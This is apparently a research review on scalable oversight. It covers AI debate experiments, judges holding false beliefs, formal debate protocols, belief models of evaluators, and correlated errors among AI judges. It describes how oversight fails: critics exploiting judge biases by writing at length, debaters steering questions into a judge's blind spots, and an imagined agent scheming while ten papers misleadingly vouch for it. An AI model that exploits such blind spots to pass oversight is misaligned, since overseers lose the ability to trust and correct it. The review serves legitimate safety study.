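| People | 20.0 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1 | 8.1 | 91.4 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 86.4 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 26.8 | 89.9 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 | 7.6 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 | 20.2 | 97.0 | 100 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further towards whichever belief they had been told to hold. Claude's accuracy with a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, which wasn't significant by itself, but judges with a false belief also did worse after the debate in all seven panel set-ups. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly improved, by almost 17 points, but still gave the wrong answer four times out of five.

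Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. It raised Claude's accuracy from 11% to 21% when the belief in Claude's instructions was false, but lowered it from 92% to 75% when the belief was true. Claude seems to have deferred to whichever adviser it heard, right or wrong. Two opposing advisers largely cancelled each other out, so Claude fell back on the belief in its instructions.

These models probably didn't hold the beliefs the way people do. Their instructions told them to respond authentically from the assigned perspective, to ignore their general knowledge, and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first two instructions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. It makes the difference between Claude and Gemini hard to interpret, because that difference could reflect how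 each model resolves conflicting instructions rather than how open it is to argument.

Debate didn't reliably help models without an assigned belief either. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop just missed statistical significance. The order of the arguments strongly affected smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. A judge this sensitive to order isn't really weighing the arguments, so there is little point in asking whether they changed its assumptions.

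Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. This would explain why people gained and most of the models didn't. It also means that people may have gained partly by learning new facts. Someone who has never heard of Concorde can learn by reading that it began commercial service in 1976, without questioning anything they were relying on.

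### Panels of judges

The researchers also combined the votes of human judges, forming 72 groups of three after the fact from participants who had read the same debate. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident members' votes counted for more. Both gains were significant, and both were larger than the same people's individual improvement of 13 points.

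Some participants then discussed the debate in small groups with a neutral coordinator, but this did not measurably improve their accuracy. It had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion, although their confidence rose by another five points. Among people who deliberated with two AI judges, accuracy went from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after deliberation, and neither change was significant.

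Among AI judges, the effect of deliberation depended on the panel's makeup. Panels of seven drawn from five different models started at 61.3%, fell to 58.3% while reading the debate, and rose to 64.3% when they deliberated afterward. The gain from deliberation was significant, but the whole process improved their score by only about three points. The researchers also gave the judges on these panels different demographic profiles, so it isn't clear whether the mixture of models or the profiles helped.

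Panels of only Claude Sonnet 4 judges didn't benefit. When three such judges had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give way, sometimes to the worse argument. In seven-judge Claude panels, minority judges who held a true belief abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those who held a false belief switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so pressure to conform did less harm there. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference, as one might expect if judges built on the same model make the same errors.

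When human participants reported a confidence of at least 75 after a debate, they were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. The model judges' confidence was misleading because it mostly followed the belief in their instructions. It was about ten points higher when their answer matched that belief, but only 3.5 points higher when the answer was correct. An overseer could reasonably give more weight to a confident person here, but a model's confidence might only show that the debate had not changed its assumption.

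### What the debaters had to argue about

Carro and colleagues required each debater to base its whole case on one of the two general statements, and told it in the prompt that it could "under no circumstances" assume the other. They did this to stop truthful models from drifting towards a shared position. As a result, every debate presented the contested belief to the judge. In one sample debate, the first speaker opens by saying that supersonic flight is an established achievement and cites Concorde. The second replies that you can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

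The study therefore tests whether people change their answers when one debater contradicts their assumption and another defends it, not whether debate would have found the assumption. None of the three obstacles described earlier could arise. In the game, the debaters didn't share the assumption, one of them always gained by attacking it, and neither could avoid the subject to please the judge, because neither knew what the judge believed.

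To test whether debaters raise an unstated assumption, researchers could use a setup like the safety assessment. They would choose a grader that misses one kind of harm, let two AIs debate the harm rate freely, and count how often either mentioned the grader. They would ask the judge before and after the debate whether the grader could be trusted. They could also vary whether the flaw helped one side or neither. If debaters rarely mentioned the grader when its flaw helped neither side, the judge's willingness to change their mind would hardly matter in those cases.

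The beliefs in the study were also fairly weak. The researchers deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, and people's average confidence before the debate was below 60 out of 100. Most people have probably never relied on a view about supersonic aircraft. An overseer who has used a grader for two years and defended it to colleagues might be harder to persuade.

### Judges with stronger opinions

Michael and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that debate might work differently on ideologically charged issues. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested debate on COVID-19 with 34 people who held mainstream views and 34 who were sceptical of those views. Participants judged factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o. They could question the debaters,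 who had sources to cite.

Debate raised overall accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Sceptics gained about as much from debate as everyone else, going from 62.0% to 69.0%. The 4.7% figure for sceptics in the paper's abstract is the margin by which their final accuracy after debate exceeded their final accuracy after consultancy, not their improvement from debate, and it wasn't statistically significant. For people with mainstream views the margin was 15.2 points, largely because consultancy made them less accurate.

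But the sceptics started only about two points behind the mainstream group. Their general outlook evidently had little effect on whether they got these claims right, so an improvement on the claims is weak evidence that anyone reconsidered the outlook. In the study by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, people with a wrong general belief started more than 40 points behind the others.

Confident answers are more informative here, because a confident mistake is closer to an assumption someone takes for granted. Among people who were wrong with an initial confidence of 70 or more, 33.3% switched to the right answer after debate and 41.9% after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who were equally confident but right, 13.1% gave up the right answer after debate and 26.7% after consultancy. For confident judges, then, debate's main advantage was protecting correct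 answers, and there is no sign that it was better at correcting wrong ones.

Rahman and colleagues also had AI judges role-play people with these beliefs. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's beliefs and 77.3% when they didn't. Debaters who know the judge's beliefs may therefore do little harm when researchers assign the sides. In the 2025 experiment on debaters' beliefs, where models tended to argue for the judge's view, they had been free to choose their side.

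### Critics who can raise anything

For a debate to bring up an assumption that nobody planned to test, the critic must be free to raise any objection and the judge must take it into account. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with simpler methods in 2024 and found mixed results when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Elasky and colleagues tried to find out when debate helps in such cases, using 976 programming problems, 120 visual logic puzzles, and five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The critic could agree or disagree with a proposed solution for any reason.

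Debate improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings, on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and reported its disagreement as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest a simple test. Before relying on debate, an overseer could see whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one critique may be enough.

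A critic trained to win can learn to exploit the judge's biases. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the weaker model acting as judge tended to favour longer answers, and in early runs the critic learned to write at length and won almost every time. After the researchers limited critiques to 150 words, the trained model's accuracy on unseen mathematics problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors. So a critic can make up for some of a judge's mistakes, at least in mathematics, where it can point to the faulty line.

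In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to beat each other. This was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges and about three points worse for stronger ones. The weakest judges probably found an agreed account easier to follow than a debate. But the procedure starts from the points the two AIs disagree about, which don't include the assumptions they share.

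In programming and logic puzzles, a judge can often test a good objection directly. For example, a critic can give an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through it. The judge can't test an objection to the grader in the safety assessment this way unless somebody has labelled examples of the harm that the grader supposedly misses. Without such examples, the judge has to decide how far to trust the critic.

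## What can be guaranteed when the judge is wrong in unknown places?

Experiments like those of Carro and colleagues show how often particular judges corrected particular mistakes. A proof could cover every possible debater, including one trying to mislead the judge, but whoever writes it must first state what the judge contributes and what counts as a right answer.

### A computation that consults a person

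*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a language model that drafts legal contracts. Every passage has to be right, but paying experts to read a whole contract for one training example would cost too much. The paper therefore describes the full check as a computation, M, that nobody intends to run in full. M is a set of instructions for breaking a question into sub-questions and combining the answers. M sends some sub-questions, called leaf questions, directly to a person, H. The theory treats H as an oracle, meaning that M receives H's answers but no information about how H reached them. M(H) is the result M would give if H answered every leaf question.

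Debate can find M(H) from very few of those answers. Suppose a contract has 1,048,576 passages and Alice claims they are all sound. She splits this into one claim about each half. Bob picks the half he thinks contains a bad passage, Alice splits that half, and so on. After 20 rounds a single passage is left, and H reads only that one. If there is a bad passage and Bob knows where it is, he wins.

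Bob may know that Alice's argument contains a mistake without knowing where it is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice claims that a huge number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime and see that it isn't, but finding a factor could take longer than either of them has, so Bob can't tell which range to challenge. In the paper's alternative protocol, Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's sub-claims, and Alice has to point to one that is too high or too low. If she can't find the flaw either, she gains almost nothing by hiding it. But an honest Alice can count on winning only if small changes in those probabilities make little difference to her conclusion.

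These results concern how to reach M(H) efficiently and leave open whether M(H) is true. In the 2023 paper's contract example, "correctness is defined by human judgement", and the 2025 paper calls the final questions to H "ground-truth oracle queries". One of the 2023 paper's main theorems has also been written in Lean, but Lean checks only what follows from the assumptions about H.

The judge's background commitments enter through the answers to the leaf questions. In a debate about the safety assessment, one leaf question might be "Would this grader flag a reply that helps someone steal passwords?" If H wrongly answers yes, M(H) may be "the model is safe", and even a debate that works perfectly will reach the same wrong result. The debate therefore guarantees only that the conclusion holds if H's answers are right. M's design also involves background commitments, because the designer decides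 which sub-questions to include. If M includes no question about the grader, H's opinion of the grader can't affect the result.

### When a few wrong answers don't matter

Random errors are fairly easy to remove. If H answers a question correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right about 94% of the time. But if a mistaken belief makes H right only 20% of the time, the majority is right only about 6% of the time. To work around a systematic error, M has to query H on different questions, and its result mustn't depend too much on any few of them.

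Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, formalize this requirement by calling a computation ε-robust if, roughly, changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. They consider this a natural requirement when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and an output that a few changed answers could reverse wouldn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing won't help if the person makes the same mistake under every wording, and a majority vote won't help if most of the people asked share the mistake.

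Robustness also lets an overseer use one untrusted AI instead of two debaters. Suppose the AI reports all of H's answers and ε is 1%. To change the output, it has to falsify more than 1% of them, so 110 random checks against H have at least a two-in-three chance of catching a false answer. If a single false answer could change the output, the overseer would have to check every one.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) made such checks more efficient and tested them with an image classifier as the oracle. The computation showed the classifier up to 67 million partial views of a handwritten digit and took a majority vote. The overseer's program needed a median of only 74 to 80 of the classifier's answers to confirm the result. But it confirmed only how the classifier had voted. The winning digit was correct because Guan and colleagues had chosen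 images on which the classifier's majority was correct. If the classifier had misread most views of a 9 as a 4, the same procedure would have confirmed 4 as the winner.

Robustness can also protect against the oracle's mistakes. If at most a fraction ε of its answers are wrong, correcting them all wouldn't change the output. To rely on this, the overseer needs some reason to think the mistakes are that few.

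### Letting the opponent overwrite answers

Many useful computations aren't robust. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), a proposal from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, the debate itself supplies the missing protection. It starts from an assumption about H:

Pr(H answers x wrongly) ≤ ε, when x comes from a distribution μ

Here μ specifies how often each question comes up. The assumption limits how many mistakes H makes, but nobody has to know where they are.

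Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it's false. Bob also chooses a classifier, a rule that may reject at most a fraction ε of questions, again measured by μ. Whenever H is asked a rejected question, Bob may replace H's answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose Alice's statement is false and she would win only because H answers some leaf questions wrongly. Those questions make up at most a fraction ε, so Bob can reject H's answers to them, substitute the right ones, and win. But if her statement is true, Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Irving considers the equilibrium between debaters with unlimited computing power, where neither can do better by changing strategy. He concludes that Alice wins exactly when some argument for her statement holds up no matter which answers are wrong, as long as they make up at most a fraction ε.

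An overseer can therefore rely on a win for Alice if the assumption about H holds. A loss shows much less, because her statement may be true but depend on too few answers. If the whole case for the safety assessment depends on one answer about the grader, Bob can overwrite that answer and win even if the grader is excellent.

An argument with many separate supports holds up better against the judge's errors. In an example adapted from the 2025 paper on obfuscated arguments, Alice claims that most of 600 studies show that a drug works, and 400 of them do. Bob could reverse 99 of the favourable answers and she would still have a majority of 301 to 299.

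Real debaters have limited computing power. Irving expects that they could account only for sets of errors they can describe efficiently, and isn't confident about what the protocol would then guarantee. Bob also has to know that H is wrong. If he shares H's mistaken belief about graders, he has no reason to correct H's answer, even though he can.

### One per cent of which questions?

The limit on H's mistakes means little unless we specify which questions it covers. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution (the questions people ordinarily receive) from the induced distribution (the leaf questions that come up once the debaters have learned to play well).

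Suppose ε is 1% and there are a million ordinary questions, all equally common. H may then answer 10,000 of them wrongly. A dishonest Alice can build her arguments so that every leaf question is one of those 10,000, which makes H wrong every time in the debates despite being right 99% of the time in ordinary use.

How bad the error rate can get depends on how far the debates shift the questions. If no question is more than k times as common in the debates as in ordinary use, then

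error rate in debates ≤ k × ε

With k = 5, H is wrong on at most 5% of the leaf questions. Steering every debate evenly into the 10,000 bad questions makes each of them 100 times as common. The limit on H's error rate is then 100%, so it rules nothing out.

Bob's power to overwrite answers can deal with this, but the choice of distribution creates a different problem. If he can overwrite 1% of answers to ordinary questions, he can correct all 10,000 bad answers, so Alice can't win by steering. But he can also overwrite the answers about all 600 drug studies, so she loses that debate even though she is right. If the 1% applies only to those 600 questions, he can overwrite just six, and she wins. This requires a much stronger assumption about H, which may then be wrong about no more than six studies. A judge who trusted a bad statistical method used in half the studies could be wrong about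 300.

Measuring H's error rate on one distribution and applying it to the other would be unsafe. An overseer might test H on ordinary questions, find an error rate below 1%, and then let Bob overwrite H's answers to 1% of the leaf questions in debates. If Alice had steered all the leaf questions into H's blind spots, Bob could correct only one answer in a hundred.

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai uses an analogy to show the opposite danger, giving Bob too much power. Dai replaces the person with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program, T. If the 1% counts all programs equally, Bob can overwrite every answer that bears on T, because those answers are a tiny share of the total. Alice can then establish only what she could have proved alone, even though the oracle never makes a mistake. Dai wasn't sure how relevant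 the analogy was. It fits questions with a small set of relevant answers better than questions with evidence from many unrelated sources.

Dai also asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question under debate, and Irving's reply didn't address this. If Bob had to choose before seeing the question, he could no longer use his whole allowance against one argument. He could still reject all of H's actual mistakes, since they don't depend on the question, but he would have to know them all in advance.

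### Using a snapshot as the classifier

Bob can't write the classifier down, because it has to cover every possible question. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters have received the question but before they argue. Anyone can then ask Cliff whether Bob rejects a leaf question, but must restore him to the saved state before asking about another. Cliff's answer to one question therefore can't depend on the others, and Bob can't change the classifier during the debate to suit his argument.

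To enforce the limit, the overseer draws questions from μ and counts how many Cliff rejects. With a limit of 1%, about ten rejections in 1,000 questions would be acceptable and 40 would not. This works only if the overseer can draw from μ. The overseer can draw from the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and recording their leaf questions, but perhaps nobody knows the natural distribution well enough to draw from it.

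Guan and colleagues' guarantee also depends on restoring a model to a saved state, and they warn that it fails if the model can keep notes in storage that the overseer doesn't restore. Cliff would presumably need the same precaution. A harder problem, which Irving acknowledges, is that Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance. Building the classifier gradually during the debate might help, but different branches of an argument can lead to the same question, which makes it hard to divide the allowance among the branches. UK AISI's list of research problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, includes the related problem of whether the debater who estimates probabilities in the 2025 protocol could block leaf questions that exploit systematic human bias.

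### How could anyone measure ε?

Dai also objected that experiments can't establish ε for many important questions, because nobody has the true answers to compare with H's. Irving gave two replies.

The first was that more resources sometimes produce more accurate answers. For example, an overseer could draw 300 questions at random from μ and give them to a team of experts with plenty of time. If the team agreed with H on all 300, the rule of three would put the rate of disagreement below 1% with 95% confidence. But H's error rate could still be higher than that, because the team may share some of H's mistakes. A team of nineteenth-century physicists wouldn't have corrected a colleague's answer about the aether, even with more time. UK AISI describes the biases of human judges as highly correlated across time and across judges.

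Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until the debates stop being useful for the intended work, and then lower it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". It gives the overseer about as much protection as possible while keeping the debates useful, but that may not be enough. If H is wrong on 3% of questions and the debates become useless once ε passes 1%, no setting is both safe and useful.

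Other approaches need such a number too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proves a limit on the chance that a fallible human checker accepts a false claim. But the proof depends on a limit on how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, which researchers have to establish separately for each application. For a conference schedule, they could estimate this by watching people compare entries with the room bookings. For questions about whether a grader recognises harm, they would already need examples of the harm.

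Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, thought a single error rate was too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or working beyond their skills, and someone manipulating them can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. He wanted AI systems to study these patterns and allow for them.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Irving's protocol limits the number of mistakes without identifying where they occur. The approach in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) requires knowing what the evaluator gets wrong, but sets no limit on how often those errors happen.

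In an early experiment, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it was holding the ball and approved. A developer who rewards whatever people approve of would reward the wrong behaviour. A developer who knows what people believed they were seeing can conclude that they like grasping, and reward actual grasping instead.

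A belief model, in their definition, has four parts:

- a set of features that the evaluator cares about, such as whether a program has a security flaw
- the true strength of each feature in everything the AI might do, written as a list of numbers λ(ξ) for each behaviour ξ
- the strength that the evaluator believes each feature to have, written b(o) for each observation o
- any known restrictions on how much the evaluator values the features

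Let r be the list of values the evaluator gives to the features. The developer doesn't know r. The evaluator's feedback on an observation o is b(o)·r, the sum of each feature's believed strength times its value. The true worth of a behaviour ξ, by the evaluator's own values, is λ(ξ)·r. The developer works out r from the feedback and b, then uses λ to calculate the behaviour's true worth.

This can fail if two different lists of values, r and r′, fit the same feedback. Lang and Forré call the remaining uncertainty about the true worth of behaviours the ambiguity. It disappears exactly when, for all permitted r and r′,

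if b(o)·r = b(o)·r′ for every o, then λ(ξ)·r = λ(ξ)·r′ for every ξ

Any difference in values that the feedback can't reveal must also leave the worth of every behaviour unchanged. One way to ensure this is for the evaluator's beliefs to vary enough that every λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of some of the b(o).

One of their toy examples is about an evaluator of computer code. Here is a simplified version with two features, a security flaw and validity, and invented scores. The first program is valid and has a flaw, so its true features are (1, 1). The evaluator misses the flaw, believes the features are (0, 1), and gives the program a score of 3. The developer learns that validity adds 3 to the score, but nothing about how the evaluator would score a flaw it noticed. The feedback doesn't rule out that the evaluator likes flaws, and if the developer guesses that it does, an AI trained on that guess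 could insert them deliberately.

The second program is also valid and has a flaw, but this time the evaluator notices the flaw and gives the program −5. A flaw must therefore be worth −8, since −8 + 3 = −5. The developer can now correct the first program's score from 3 to −5, although the evaluator never found the flaw in it.

If the belief model is wrong, the correction can do harm. Suppose the developer mixes up the two cases, and thinks the evaluator noticed the flaw in the first program and missed it in the second. The developer would then infer values of −5 for validity and +8 for a flaw, which fit both scores perfectly. A third program that was valid, had no flaw and scored 3 would expose the mistake, unless the developer explained that score by assuming the evaluator had another false belief.

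Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to know an evaluator's beliefs exactly, but they prove that a substitute model is enough if the ambiguity disappears in it and it can represent every combination of feedback and true worth that the real model can. They suggest taking the substitute's features from the internal representations of a very capable AI. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, the developer might instruct that AI to think like a human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that may have the same blind spots. They call the possibility of this imitation their "most precarious assumption".

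Even with a perfect belief model, the evaluator has to recognise each kind of problem at least sometimes, unless the developer has other information about how much the evaluator would mind it. If no evaluator has ever recognised a certain kind of harm, more feedback of the same sort won't reveal how much evaluators would mind it. The method also corrects only the evaluator's beliefs about what the AI did and takes their values as given, so it wouldn't correct someone who knew exactly how few tests the AI had run and was wrongly satisfied.

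An overseer could combine the two approaches, and Irving expects other methods to handle mistakes in known places. If H were wrong on 3% of questions, and trust in one bad grader caused five-sixths of those mistakes, the overseer could correct the answers about that grader and set ε at 0.5% for the rest. The overseer would have to estimate both the error rate and the grader's share of the mistakes from questions with trustworthy answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of alignment research consists of tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so trustworthy answers will be hardest to find for those tasks.

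## Do more overseers help if they share the same assumptions?

An overseer who can't tell where a judge is wrong might add more judges and accept the majority verdict. The classical argument for this is the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) states the theorem for voters who decide independently between two options and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Adding more such voters makes the majority more reliable.

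Judges who share a background commitment don't decide independently. Suppose seven AI judges read the safety assessment, and all of them learned from similar text that automated graders can generally be trusted. If one judge accepts the assessment for that reason, the other six probably will too, whether or not the grader used in this assessment works. People who trained in the same field and use the same methods can also make the same mistakes. Agreement among overseers, human or AI, is good evidence only if some of them would probably have disagreed had the conclusion been false.

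### Seven judges can count as one

Judges have correlated errors when they tend to make mistakes on the same questions. The correlation ρ is 0 if knowing that one judge is wrong doesn't help to predict whether another is, and 1 if they are always wrong together. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of n judges' errors has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average for n_eff independent judges would have variance σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

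n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kaur applies the same correction to variants of a test template, and Kohli (2026) applies it to AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. When ρ is positive, n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges the overseer adds.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured ρ for juries that consisted of one model answering the same question several times, with some randomness in its output. One of their tests was LLMBar, a deliberately tricky set of 419 examples in which a judge has to pick the better of two answers. On it, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax models. With a typical value from each range, a jury of seven comes to

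7 / (1 + 6 × 0.95) ≈ 1.04 judges for Qwen3

7 / (1 + 6 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4 judges for MiniMax

The first number is so low because the judges tend to be wrong on the same cases. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time and ρ is 0.95, then when one judge is wrong, any other judge has a 96% chance of being wrong too.

The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% on LLMBar with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Since it was wrong more often than right, five independent votes would have lowered its score to about 43%. The rise from one vote to five is eight questions and may be chance. Across all the single-model juries, predictions based on independent votes were typically off by eight or nine percentage points, while predictions based on correlated votes were never off by more than two.

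Yang and colleagues found that juries mixing models from different companies also did worse than independent voters would have, though they don't report a correlation for these juries. Kohli reports one for nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

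The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation of independent voting. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If the judges were independent, about 0.02% would be expected to be wrong. Models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

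Other panels have done somewhat better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling product data for online shops, 21 judge set-ups were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still outperformed every individual member. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family contributed more than adding one with a new prompt. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models, the best of ten three-judge juries beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

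Kohli's data may contain an example of a shared commitment. In about half of the cases where all nine model judges were wrong, they saw a contradiction where most people saw none. The judges may have a looser standard than people for what counts as a contradiction. A tenth judge with the same standard would have agreed with them.

The measured correlation can also miss shared commitments. Because Kohli scored the judges against the majority of human annotators, a mistake that the models share with most annotators counts as correct and doesn't raise ρ. An overseer who measures ρ for judges of safety assessments would have the same problem if the people who wrote the answer key trusted the same graders as the judges did. The effective number is therefore more reliable for detecting redundancy in a panel than for confirming its independence.

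### When the judge resembles the model

A judge can also share assumptions with the model it is judging. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them.

They needed a measure of resemblance that two models wouldn't score highly on just because both were usually right. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. The basic measure is

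(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these models actually matched on 91% of questions, they would score 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers.

In the experiment, 39 models each answered 8,707 hard problems twice, once by multiple choice and once in their own words. Nine judges marked the free answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them more, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this arises because better models also tend to resemble good judges more, but the relationship remained for all nine judges after controlling for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's,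 although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

Judges can favour related models without recognising them. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own beliefs, so it tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Kohli's panel shows something similar. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, while seven judges with the full panel's average correlation would have been worth 2.09. Part of the trend might come from mistakes in the answer keys, since capable models that answered those questions correctly would be marked wrong together. All the models in both studies are out of date. Still, the trend is a reason not to assume that upgrading every judge on a panel will make it more independent.

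### What people know and models don't

People are an obvious source of errors that differ from an AI's. Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent as AI panels, although the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. A person can correct an AI if they know something it doesn't, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Confirmation Bias* that such knowledge explains much of an early success in scalable oversight.

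In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. One hopeful interpretation was that people had learned to question the model and catch its errors. When Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and did best when they sent none. People may have asked more about harder questions, so this doesn't prove that the conversations were useless, but it fits with people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

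That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anybody assessing an argument. Suppose the questions have two possible answers, and a person knows 30% of them and guesses the rest. Alone, the person scores 65%. If the model is right 70% of the time, including on the questions the person knows, together they score

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%

The nine-point gain over the model comes entirely from questions the person can answer and the model gets wrong. If the model improves to 95%, the pair scores 96.5%, a gain of only 1.5 points. The gain disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can. In all these cases, the person catches none of the model's mistakes on the other 70% of questions, which are the ones an overseer needs help with.

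The same researchers then ran two experiments on subjects most people know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban. In the first, 192 people answered questions with two options after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, significantly more often than the people who talked to it, who were right 69% of the time. People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone.

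The main experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people who accepted all of them would have done about as well.

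After the research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction supports an answer only to the extent that the search would have found one if the answer were wrong. Suppose research turns up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. Finding nothing should then multiply the odds that the answer is right by 0.98/0.8, or about 1.2, while finding a contradiction should divide them by ten. People who updated this way would often gain a little confidence in a wrong answer and sometimes lose a lot, so their average confidence in wrong answers, measured as the logarithm of the odds, would fall. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to searches that found nothing.

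The suggested questions may have failed because they came from the model that made the mistake. For the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Similarly, someone checking the safety assessment with questions from the AI that wrote it could spend a day confirming the arithmetic and the episode count.

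Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods and caution that stronger ones, such as debate over several rounds, may do better. They recommend comparing any method with accepting the answer a model would give anyway. Ordinary consultancy is easier to beat, because an overseer who always defers to an adviser who is wrong half the time scores only 50%.

### Ten sound papers and one theory

Shared assumptions can also mislead an overseer who has many pieces of sound research. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an AI agent has written ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty. But all ten rely on the same theory of AI behaviour, the persona selection model, and the overseer doesn't know this.

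Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each paper's result is twice as likely if the new agent isn't scheming. An overseer who treats the ten as independent multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Starting from even odds, they put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that if it is, the papers would have had the same results either way. The ten results are then less likely under scheming by a factor of only

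1 / (0.9/1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 9.9

which leaves the chance of scheming at about 9%. More papers based on the same theory can never raise that factor above 10, whereas one paper that tested the theory might.

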